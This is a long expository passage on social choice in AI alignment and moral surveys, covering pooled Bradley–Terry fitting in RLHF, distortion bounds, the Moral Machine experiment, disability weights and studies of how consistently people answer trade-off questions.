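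On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model agreed with the Borda count on 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. The Borda count used rankings sampled from the 1.3 million fitted models, so the test shows that one averaged model can stand in for all of them. It does not measure how well the fitted models describe the voters. If they describe them badly, the averaged model could match the fitted models perfectly and still be wrong about what people want.

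There is reason to doubt the individual models. The typical voter made about 14 choices, which is too few to determine 23 weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted Bradley–Terry models to 200 Moral Machine users who had made more choices, about 69 each on average, and tested them on choices held back from the fitting. The models were right 60.1% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were also overconfident. Their log loss, a score that punishes confident mistakes, was 1.005, while someone who always said "50%" would have scored a better 0.693. (These models used only the counts of the 20 character types and left out the law and the difference between passengers and pedestrians, which probably made them worse.)

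Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out when averaged over more than a million voters. But averaging wouldn't correct for the extra influence of predictable voters, or for a feature the designers left out.

### Pooling the answers first

Chatbot developers usually don't model people individually. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many people compare pairs of replies, and the developers fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, as if they came from one person. The model treats disagreement between people as noise. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly under this model.

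Pooling implicitly applies a voting rule. If the model can give each reply any score, the best fit predicts exactly as many wins for each reply as it actually had. If a reply won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. When every pair appears equally often, a reply with more wins must therefore have a higher score. Counting a reply's wins over all others gives its Borda count, so the pooled model ranks replies in Borda order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with this observation.

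In practice the model must also score replies that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features. Ge and colleagues showed that, under this restriction, the pooled model can rank one option above another that everyone prefers. Their proof uses six options, and the following invented example has the same structure. Two-thirds of users give a reply 1 point for each sentence and 4 for each source. The other third take off 1 point for each sentence and don't care about sources.

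| Reply | Sentences | Sources | Score for the majority | Score for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 20 | 123 | −43 |
| B | 41 | 20 | 121 | −41 |
| C | 23 | 20 | 103 | −23 |
| D | 21 | 20 | 101 | −21 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

Everyone prefers F to E, the majority for its source and the minority for its brevity. But if every user ranks all six replies, the best-fitting pooled model ranks E above F, because it gives each sentence about five times the weight of a source. Length gets this much weight because two-thirds of users prefer the longer reply in all 14 other pairs. Length alone explains those answers well, and together they outweigh the single comparison between E and F.

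This violates Pareto optimality, which requires the result to preserve any unanimous preference between two options. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if the majority preferences on every pair form a single ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the result must be that ranking. Here it would be A, B, C, D, F, E. Ge and colleagues proved that both failures occur for a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry.

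Learning each person's weights first and averaging them afterwards can't break unanimity in this way. If F scores higher than E under everyone's weights, it also scores higher under the average. With two voters from the majority and one from the minority, the averaged weights are 1/3 for a sentence and 8/3 for a source, which gives F 3 points and E 1. (Averaging doesn't guarantee majority consistency, because one person with very large weights can outweigh the rest.)

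Ge and colleagues propose a different fix. From the options that can come first under some set of weights without contradicting a unanimous preference, their rule picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills each later place in the same way. The rule satisfies both requirements and runs in polynomial time. They present it as a theoretical result and did not set out to outperform existing training methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violates each requirement less often than the usual fit, on both real and synthetic data.

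### A mild majority and an intense minority

A pooled model that can assign any scores can still rank options wrongly when people differ in how much they care. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a recipe with or without allergy warnings. Of 100 users, 70 slightly prefer the reply without warnings and gain 0.1 in utility from it. The other 30 have allergies and gain 1 from the warnings. Average utility is 0.3 with the warnings and 0.07 without them.

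Whether this shows in the pooled answers depends on how noisy they are. Suppose each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model in which utilities are multiplied by a number β, so a higher β makes choices more decisive. If β is 10, the 30 almost always choose the warnings, while the 70 choose the reply without them 73% of the time. That reply wins 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. If β is 2, the 70 choose almost at random, the 30 still choose the warnings 88% of the time, and the warnings win 58% of comparisons. At very high β, everybody always picks their favourite and the warnings lose by 70 to 30, because strength of feeling affects the data only through the noise in people's answers.

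*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measured how bad this can get. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best option. In the recipe example, the ratio is 0.3/0.07, or about 4.3, when β is 10.

With utilities between 0 and 1 and one comparison per user, they proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

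(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. This is about 1.08 for a β of 1 and 5 for a β of 10.

The 5 can be seen in a simple example. For every user who gains 1 from option a and nothing from the others, there are 20 who gain nothing from a and 0.01 from each of the others. Option a is therefore five times as good on average (1 against 20 × 0.01). With β at 10, the one user chooses a almost every time and each of the 20 chooses it 47.5% of the time, so a wins half its comparisons. The other options also win half of theirs against each other, so every pair of options splits evenly. If each user answers only one question, no amount of data can show which option is a. More questions per user might help a method that tracks who gave which answers, but the bound still applies to the Borda count and many other standard rules.

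The Borda count can do worse than this minimum. Its distortion is at most the square of the same expression, which is about 25 when β is 10, and is at least about β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of replies, also fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. Its top chatbot could in principle serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one.

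During training, developers also keep the chatbot close to its starting behaviour. This can cause problems when there is a third reply that most users love but the chatbot almost never produces. If most of the comparisons involve that reply, the scores of the other two depend mainly on how often each beats it. A reply that a tiny group loves and everyone else finds worthless can win a few of those comparisons, and so score higher than one that most people mildly like. The chatbot can't move far enough from its starting behaviour to give the popular reply, so it learns to give the tiny group's favourite. In such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

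An alternative, Nash learning, looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture beats on average, and it always achieves the best possible guarantee. That guarantee is still 5 when β is 10, and in the recipe example Nash learning would also leave out the warnings. Like every other method, it lacks information about intensity. These are all worst cases, and they don't show how often such cases occur in real populations.

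### Adding up what a model does to people

Wojtowicz and colleagues found a way to calculate who gains and who loses from a model. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the system for self-driving cars. A model that chooses between pairs of options will, on average, deliver more of some features and less of others than a coin toss would. They call the list of these differences the model's *impact*. To calculate a person's welfare, they multiply each difference by her weight for that feature and add up the results.

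This makes welfare linear. Doubling an impact doubles everyone's gains and losses, and an equal mix of two models gives everyone the average of what they would get from each. The impacts that some model can achieve or approach form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best one is a linear program, as it was for the logarithmic rule. Utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities, is highest if the model uses the average of everyone's weights and always picks the option with the higher score. Noothigattu and colleagues' system does this, so it maximises total utility if the sizes of the fitted weights measure how much people care.

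Pooled training has the same impact as picking one of the labellers (the people who compare replies) at random for every question and copying that person's choice. This is because the best-fitting model matches the average features of the options that people chose. The result holds only if the chatbot faces the same mix of questions in use as in training and chooses with the probabilities the model gives. With a β of 10, such a chatbot would leave out the allergy warnings 51% of the time. Gölz and colleagues instead consider a chatbot trained to maximise the score, which would leave the warnings out every time unless something constrained it.

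Copying a randomly chosen person is strategyproof if people report only which option they prefer. A person's report matters only if she is chosen, and then she does best by reporting her real preference. More generally, a system remains strategyproof if it settles each question by any vote in which support for an option never hurts that option. Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the separate decisions need not be consistent with a single set of weights.

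Pooled training loses this property when answers are noisy. When they answer honestly, the 70 users who mildly dislike the warnings choose against them 73% of the time. If they always did so, the share of replies with warnings would fall from 49% to 30%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this setting everyone whose answers count gains by exaggerating, and gains more by exaggerating more.

Strategyproofness can also lower average utility. Drawing a random user gives the warnings 30% of the time, which yields lower average utility than tossing a coin. The possible loss from drawing people at random has no upper limit, and the worst cases again involve a few people with strong preferences opposed by many with weak ones.

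A designer can also set a floor under each person's welfare. Since welfare is linear, a floor is one more constraint in the linear program. In the recipe example, including the warnings every time would leave each of the 70 users 0.05 worse off than under a coin toss. If nobody may end up more than 0.03 worse off, the chatbot can include the warnings only 80% of the time, and the average gain falls from 0.115 to 0.069. If nobody may end up worse off at all, no improvement on the coin toss is possible. A floor protects whoever is losing, which here is the mildly inconvenienced majority. With many kinds of question, the chatbot could make up their loss on other questions, and floors would reduce the average gain by less.

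Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best model under a set of floors also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight on the people whose floors bind. The calculation determines those extra weights, so the designer doesn't have to choose them.

### Four sets of real choices

They applied these methods to recorded choices about kidney patients, food donations, chatbot replies and Moral Machine crashes. In the table, the majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 0.60 means a typical question splits people 80 to 20. The last column gives the share of the highest possible total welfare lost by copying a random person.

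| | Choices per person | Accuracy on unseen choices | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 480 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot replies | 57 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against an option, but disagreed on how much it should matter. On crashes and chatbot replies, substantial numbers of people also disagreed on whether many of the features should count for or against an option.

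This difference affects which rules can work. A trade-off value is a positive number, which assumes that people agree on whether each activity is good or bad. If one person likes long replies and another dislikes them, one of them has a negative exchange rate between length and sources. A negative number has no logarithm, so neither the logarithmic rule nor the geometric-mean rule can use it. Those rules suit the kidney and food questions much better than the other two. Averaging weights works in all four cases, but where people disagree on direction, the weights partly cancel out, and the result may suit few of them.

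People who agree on the direction in which each factor should count can still disagree about decisions. Copying a random person lost more welfare on food donations than on chatbot replies, even though people agreed on those directions for food. Two people can both want to help poor recipients and keep delivery trips short, yet disagree whenever the poorer recipient is further away. The majority margin measures disagreement about actual cases, and the losses in the table follow it exactly.

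For chatbot replies, Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared the welfare of 2,387 people. Maximising total utility, pooling the answers and copying a random person each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Welfare floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare somewhat, and a small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that reduction.

These are calculations from fitted weights, and nobody measured how users felt about the results. They share the models' weaknesses, which matters most for the Moral Machine. Wojtowicz and colleagues randomly split each person's Moral Machine choices into two halves and used each half to calculate how much each participant's inclusion helps or harms each of the others. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.90 for the kidney choices.

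### What a weighted sum leaves out

The whole impact calculation assumes that utility is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. The list can include squares and products of features, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. For example, a squared term can capture a voter's view that the tenth extra year of life matters more than the fortieth, and the same mathematics still applies. But that voter then has no single trade-off value between years of life and years of waiting, because her rate of exchange depends on how many years of life are already at stake.

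Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether adding squared terms improved their models. The squared terms raised accuracy on kidney patients from 87.8% to 89.1%, close to the limit set by people's inconsistent answers to repeated questions. They made predictions worse on food and the Moral Machine, because each person had made too few choices to estimate the extra weights, and had mixed results on chatbot replies. Using the simpler model when the squared one was true would have reduced total welfare by between 0.9% and 4.0%. Leaving out squared terms therefore seems to be a minor problem for these four datasets.

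Missing features are more serious, because a model can't give weight to something its features don't describe. If a user cares whether a reply is honest, and the features describe only its length, tone and format, the program will attribute her choices to whichever of those correlates with honesty. Her calculated welfare could then rise while the replies get worse for her, and setting a minimum for calculated welfare wouldn't protect her.

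Some moral views also cannot be expressed as finite weights. A person may hold that a car must never swerve into someone who is crossing legally, however many lives it would save. A program would still fit a finite weight to her answers, based on the group sizes in the survey, and the averaged model would treat her principle as a strong preference that enough lives could outweigh.

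## Large surveys of public trade-offs

Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting system on data from a survey by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who wanted to find out what people around the world expect of self-driving cars. Between June 2016 and December 2017, their website collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), they say policymakers should know these opinions but need not follow them.

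### How the website built its crashes

Users saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. One group of characters would die if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of six attributes (species, number, age, fitness, gender and social status) and one that was completely random. For an age dilemma, the program picked pairs of characters who differed only in age, such as a boy and a man, and put the younger of each pair in one group and the older in the other. It then randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This procedure could produce about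 26 million different dilemmas.

Because of the randomisation, younger groups were no more likely than older ones to be crossing legally or to be in the car's path. If users spared the younger groups more often, age must have been the reason.

The design was less suited to measuring exchange rates. The two groups in an age dilemma were the same size, and in a number dilemma the larger group was the smaller one plus extra characters. Users never had to choose between one child and two adults, except perhaps in the random dilemma. The main results therefore show that users preferred to spare the young and to spare more lives, but not how many older people they would sacrifice for one child.

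### The average marginal component effect

For each attribute, Awad and colleagues report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when that attribute changes and the others vary at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the AMCE in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014) for conjoint experiments, which are surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several ways, such as political candidates or immigrants. It is still one of the quantities researchers most often estimate in these experiments, according to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026).

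The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means users spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%, since every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one. Users had a moderate preference for pedestrians who were crossing legally, and weaker ones for executives over homeless people, athletes over large people, and women over men. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weaker still. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, or roughly 53% against 47%.

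These effect sizes depend partly on how the website paired the groups. Awad and colleagues expected that the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status would have been half as large if half the dilemmas had paired groups of the same kind, such as men against men. The effect of age would then have been about 0.25, even with people's opinions unchanged.

### When the average opposes the majority

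A feature can have a positive average marginal component effect (AMCE) when most people prefer the alternative. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that this can happen even if every respondent's preferences are perfectly consistent.

Suppose five users judge crashes that differ only in the groups' ages and whether each group is crossing legally. Two users always spare the younger group. The other three always spare the group crossing legally if only one is, and otherwise spare the older group.

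| Younger group | Older group | Votes to spare the younger | Votes to spare the older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Legal | 2 | 3 |
| Legal | Illegal | 5 | 0 |
| Illegal | Legal | 2 | 3 |
| Illegal | Illegal | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 11 | 9 |

The younger group gets 11 of the 20 votes, or 55%, so the AMCE is 0.10 in favour of the young. Yet three of the five users would spare the old if everything else were equal, and a car that followed the majority in each kind of crash would spare the older group in three of the four. The AMCE favours the young because two users care about age above all, while the other three let the law override it. *Discussion* (Imai, 2020) reproduces Abramson and colleagues' own example, in which three of five voters prefer male candidates but care more about party, and the AMCE for being male is −1/15.

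The result also depends on the mix of cases. If both groups in the table always had the same legal status, the young would get 40% of the votes and the AMCE would be −0.20. Imai therefore warns researchers not to make every combination of attributes equally likely without a reason. Nobody knows the right mix for crashes, because there is no known figure for how often such dilemmas occur on real roads.

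Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, three of whom introduced the statistic, accept the mathematics but defend the AMCE. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so it matters how strongly voters feel about each difference. Most voters are right-handed and might choose a right-handed candidate over an otherwise identical left-handed one, but handedness would rarely decide their vote. Counting the people who prefer each attribute would make handedness look important, but its AMCE would be close to zero. The AMCE also equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, which is what most election researchers want to know. Imai concludes that the two sides agree on what the statistic measures and disagree only about how useful it is for studying elections.

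For cars, the equivalent of a vote share is the behaviour of a car that copies a randomly chosen user in every crash. A legislature would need a different number to know whether most people support a rule of sparing the young. Still, an AMCE of 0.49 makes a majority on the other side barely possible. A consistent user who would spare the old when all else is equal can spare the young in at most half of the age dilemmas. Whenever the circumstances lead her to spare the younger group, swapping the two groups' circumstances would lead her to spare the older one. If all users were consistent and answered equally often, at most 51% of them could favour the old when all else is equal. For the weaker preferences, the same calculation does not rule out even a large majority on the other side.

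Real users aren't perfectly consistent. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight well-known conjoint studies in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. Their results were much the same as the originals, but they found that a large part of the variation in people's answers was effectively random noise. Someone who clicks at random spares each group half the time, which pulls every measured effect towards zero.

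### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and an algorithm found three clusters of countries with similar results. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

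The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. The clusters hardly differed in how much they favoured pedestrians over passengers, or people crossing legally over those who weren't. Across 72 countries, those culturally further from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, tended to give answers less similar to those from the United States (a correlation of 0.49).

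The project's website shows these differences on a scale on which 0 is the country with the weakest preference and 1 the country with the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores for four countries:

| | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
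| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that its preference for saving more people was the weakest of the 117 countries on the scale. It does not mean that Japanese users were indifferent to the number of people saved.

Individual characteristics mattered less. Among the 492,921 users who gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, none of these characteristics reversed any preference. For example, both men and women favoured sparing women, but women did so more strongly.

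Recent work mostly reuses existing survey answers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to the choices of each of 137 countries and treats each country as one voter, so a small country has the same weight as a large one. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their nine effects are from the human averages. Neither paper tests whether the original results were right, and the second uses the average answers of website visitors as a standard for language models.

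In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann showed the original pictures to 34 people in a laboratory while recording their brain activity, and replicated most of the choices Awad and colleagues had found. A sample this small can confirm a strong preference but provides very little evidence about differences between countries.

### Who answered, and how carefully

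Users found the website themselves, often because a friend had shared a result. Of roughly 586,000 who gave demographic details, only 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the census on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference concerning pedestrians and passengers. This is reassuring, but reweighting on these traits can't correct for other differences between people who choose to answer such questions and people who don't.

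Collecting millions of answers makes the random error tiny (the standard error for age is 0.0008) but doesn't reduce this kind of bias. A much smaller random sample of a country's adults would be better evidence of what people there think. Awad and colleagues chose to reach many countries instead, because recruiting representative samples in hundreds of them would have been nearly impossible.

The answers are also quick reactions to cartoons. Users didn't have to hear arguments or give reasons, and the pictures left out most of what makes real crashes hard, such as uncertainty about who is in front of the car and who would die. Awad and colleagues add that people may change their minds once self-driving cars start killing identifiable victims. They didn't want policymakers to treat the data as decisive, and hoped governments would then hold public consultations.

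### The German rule and the missing option

In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving issued what Awad and colleagues describe as the first official guidelines for such dilemmas. Its rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which nearly matches the survey's strongest result. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with respondents' preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues warn that governments with such a rule will have to explain it and will face a backlash when a car kills children, but they don't conclude that Germany should change the rule.

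The clash may be partly due to how the website asked its questions. Users had to choose one group or the other, so nobody could say that age shouldn't count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to answer with or without a third option of treating both groups' lives equally. Without it, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When the option was available, 97.9% chose equal treatment of men and women, and about 80% chose equal treatment of children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every question except whether to save many people over few.

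Equal treatment means a trade-off ratio of exactly 1, which a forced choice can't record. Someone who thinks a woman's life is worth 1.01 men's lives gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is worth 10. Someone who thinks the two are worth the same might also give that answer, to break the tie.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They said the third option could equally have been described as "indiscriminately" killing children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in another study, of 843 Americans, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted to spare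 people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. For half the questions, support for equality was between 16 and 27 percentage points lower than with the earlier wording.

Awad and colleagues also have unpublished data from sliders that users could set after finishing a session. Each attribute had its own slider, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment, and 585,531 users moved at least one. The most common position was equality for gender and fitness, but not for species, number, age or law. On social status, users had favoured executives over homeless people in the crash scenarios but chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suspect that the scenarios had revealed a bias that those users would not want a car to act on.

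The two teams' data therefore agree fairly well on gender, fitness and status, where people prefer equal treatment if given that option. They disagree about age, and neither method settles the disagreement. The sliders' starting positions were estimated from each user's earlier choices and may have influenced the final positions, and the users were the same self-selected group. Bigman and Gray's main samples were closer to representative, but covered two Western countries and asked about general policies. Perhaps many people support equal treatment as a policy but would still save the child in a particular crash. If so, public opposition to Germany's rule 9 would depend on whether a poll asked about the rule or about a particular crash.

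Both surveys also gave users no way to say that a car shouldn't make these choices at all, because they could only choose between two crashes. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave such decisions to a human driver rather than an AI system.

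### Disability weights

Health officials already rely on trade-offs from public surveys. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much healthy life each disease and injury takes away worldwide. To add years of illness to years lost through early death, it gives every condition a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state equivalent to death. At a weight of 0.2, five years with a condition count as much as one lost year of life. The ratio of two weights is a trade-off value.

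The study's early weights came from panels of health professionals. For the 2010 edition, Joshua Salomon and colleagues surveyed the public instead and published the results in *The Lancet* in 2012. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 answered on an open website. Respondents read short, plain descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier.

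Salomon and colleagues turned the answers into a scale using a model similar to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which puts two conditions further apart the more people agree on who is healthier. The scale shows the order of the 220 conditions and the distances between them, but not how any of them compares with death. On the website, the researchers therefore also asked people to compare two health programmes, one preventing 1,000 rapid deaths and the other preventing a larger number of cases of a lasting illness. If people regard preventing 5,000 cases as equivalent to preventing 1,000 deaths, the illness has a weight of 0.2. The researchers used these answers to fix the scale for all the other conditions.

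Countries seemed to agree closely. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. In a 2013 critique, the health economist Erik Nord argued that the study overstated this agreement and that the meaning of its weights was unclear. Correlation is a weak test of agreement on trade-offs, because it would stay the same if one country thought every condition twice as bad as another country did. And the people interviewed at home or by telephone only compared pairs of conditions, so the comparison with death came entirely from website users, who were much better educated than the world's population.

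The short descriptions caused a more visible problem. In the 2010 weights, complete hearing loss scored 0.033 and blindness 0.195, so a year of blindness was as bad as about six years of deafness. Salomon and colleagues then rewrote some of the descriptions and surveyed another 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The new description of deafness mentioned its effect on communication. In the revised weights, published in 2015, complete hearing loss scored 0.215 and blindness 0.187, so a year of blindness was as bad as about ten months of deafness. Public opinion about deafness is unlikely to have changed that much in a few years, so most of the difference probably came from a few added words.

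Later editions of the study have continued to use these surveys, and governments consult the study's estimates when they set health priorities. Respondents judged which of two people was healthier, which is closer to a factual judgement than to a preference about public spending. The surveys didn't ask about spending, and someone can think that a deaf person is healthier than a blind one without wanting a health ministry to spend less on deafness.

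## Experiments on how people answer trade-off questions

Adding a few words made deafness count more than six times as heavily in the disability weights. Every rule for combining answers takes them as given, so it also matters whether a person gives the same answer when she reads the same words again, and whether her answers are consistent with one another.

### The same question on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. The larger of two studies recruited 82 people online, of whom 52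 gave enough answers to analyse.

Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people stuck to their choice at least 99% of the time. People disagreed with each other on the other three, and on average between 12% and 14% of a person's answers on these went against the choice that person made more often. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These percentages understate how often participants would answer differently in a second survey. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time gives different answers on two random occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Some participants wavered much more than others, and accounting for this lowers the group's figure to about 20%.

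Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, and people were most inconsistent when the model gave the two patients similar scores. This closeness predicted inconsistency better than anything else they tested. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. On one hard pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average over answers that broke with their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. When a pop-up asked them to confirm a choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the inconsistency either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did.

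To learn a person's exchange rate, such as how many years on the waiting list they would trade for a year of life, a researcher needs to ask about pairs that the person finds nearly equal, but the person's answers are least reliable on those pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions. A better comparison is with an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule. That participant's session models agreed 88.6% of the time. So slightly more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions probably comes from fitting a model to so few answers, and the rest from the person.

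### Changes of mind

When someone gives different answers to the same question, a designer can ask again and average the answers if the differences are just noise. But if the person is changing their mind, the average will include a view they no longer hold.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but larger experiment, in which 404 people completed three to five sessions each. Between 6% and 20% of answers changed, depending on the pair. Keswani and colleagues argue that this is more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult and when they took more features into account. But someone with fixed weights and random errors would also change their answers most often when the two options were close in value, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

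Comparing sessions over time gives better evidence. If people's weights were fixed and their errors random, models of two sessions should agree equally well whether the sessions were one day or ten days apart. Agreement tended to fall as the gap grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 least stable people, a model trained on one session also made more errors on sessions further away in time, in three of four tests.

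About half the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should learn from their last session. But they may instead have been tired and stopped reading the full list of features, and then the first session would be the better one to learn from. Their choices are consistent with both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well.

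Keswani's group had already interviewed 20 people about such choices for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. So some people seem to form a view while answering, although 20 interviews are too few to tell how common this is.

The interviewees also reasoned in different ways. Some weighed the features against each other, some discarded most of them to make the choice simpler, and some gave each patient points for favourable attributes. Counting points can produce choices that no set of weights can reproduce. Take these invented patients:

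| | Years of life gained | Years waiting | Dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Patient B | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Patient C | 10 | 7 | 1 |

Suppose a voter compares two patients at a time on three features, giving a point to whichever patient is ahead on each. Patient A can beat B by two points to one, while B beats C and C beats A. This is Condorcet's paradox within one person, with features in place of voters. She would give the same answers on a retest, but a fitted weighted sum would still get at least one of her three choices wrong. Weighted sums predicted most kidney choices well in the tests by Wojtowicz and colleagues, but good prediction doesn't show that people reason by weighing features.

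### Do people's own ratios multiply?

Health economists have tested the consistency requirement directly, often with person trade-off questions, the type used to link the disability weights to death. For example, they might ask how many people a health service would have to cure of blindness in one eye to do as much good as curing ten people of total blindness.

Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, put such questions to 20 people, mostly students. When asked simply how many times worse one condition was than another, they rated one-eyed blindness 0.138 times as bad as total blindness on average, and total blindness 0.174 times as bad as being both blind and deaf. Multiplying these ratios implies that one-eyed blindness is 0.024 times as bad as being blind and deaf. When the same people compared those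 two conditions directly, they said 0.106, more than four times as much.

Later experiments showed the same inconsistency. In *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, Baron and Ubel (2002) questioned 114 people online and found that the direct ratio was on average 1.52 times the product of the ratios for its two steps. They found the inconsistency again in another 68 people. In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) tested 39 master's students, and none met even a minimum version of the requirement that the direct ratio equal this product.

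Baron and colleagues think this happens because people distinguish too little between large and small ratios. In the extreme case, someone answers "half" to every question, so her two steps imply a quarter but her direct answer is still a half. A sense of fairness might otherwise explain the result, since people may want to give every patient some chance of treatment however mild the condition, but the 20 students were comparing how bad the conditions were, with no treatment to hand out.

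In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003) asked 130 residents of York to compare giving five extra years of life to people in different age groups. In one version of the questionnaire, a person in the respondent's lowest-ranked group counted for 0.59 of a person in the middle group, who counted for 0.52 of a person in the top group. Multiplying these gives 0.31 for the lowest group relative to the top, but when respondents compared those two groups directly, the average answer was 0.43.

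The averages matched much better once Dolan and Tsuchiya removed everyone whose answers were out of order, such as people for whom the gap between top and bottom was no larger than the gap between top and middle. I would not want a public vote to use that filter, because it would have excluded 40% of people aged 65 and over but only 17% of those aged 16 to 34, on a question about whether the old or the young should come first. The filter also did not make individuals consistent. In the version above, three-quarters of those who remained still gave a direct answer above the product, and a minority with large errors in the other direction balanced them out.

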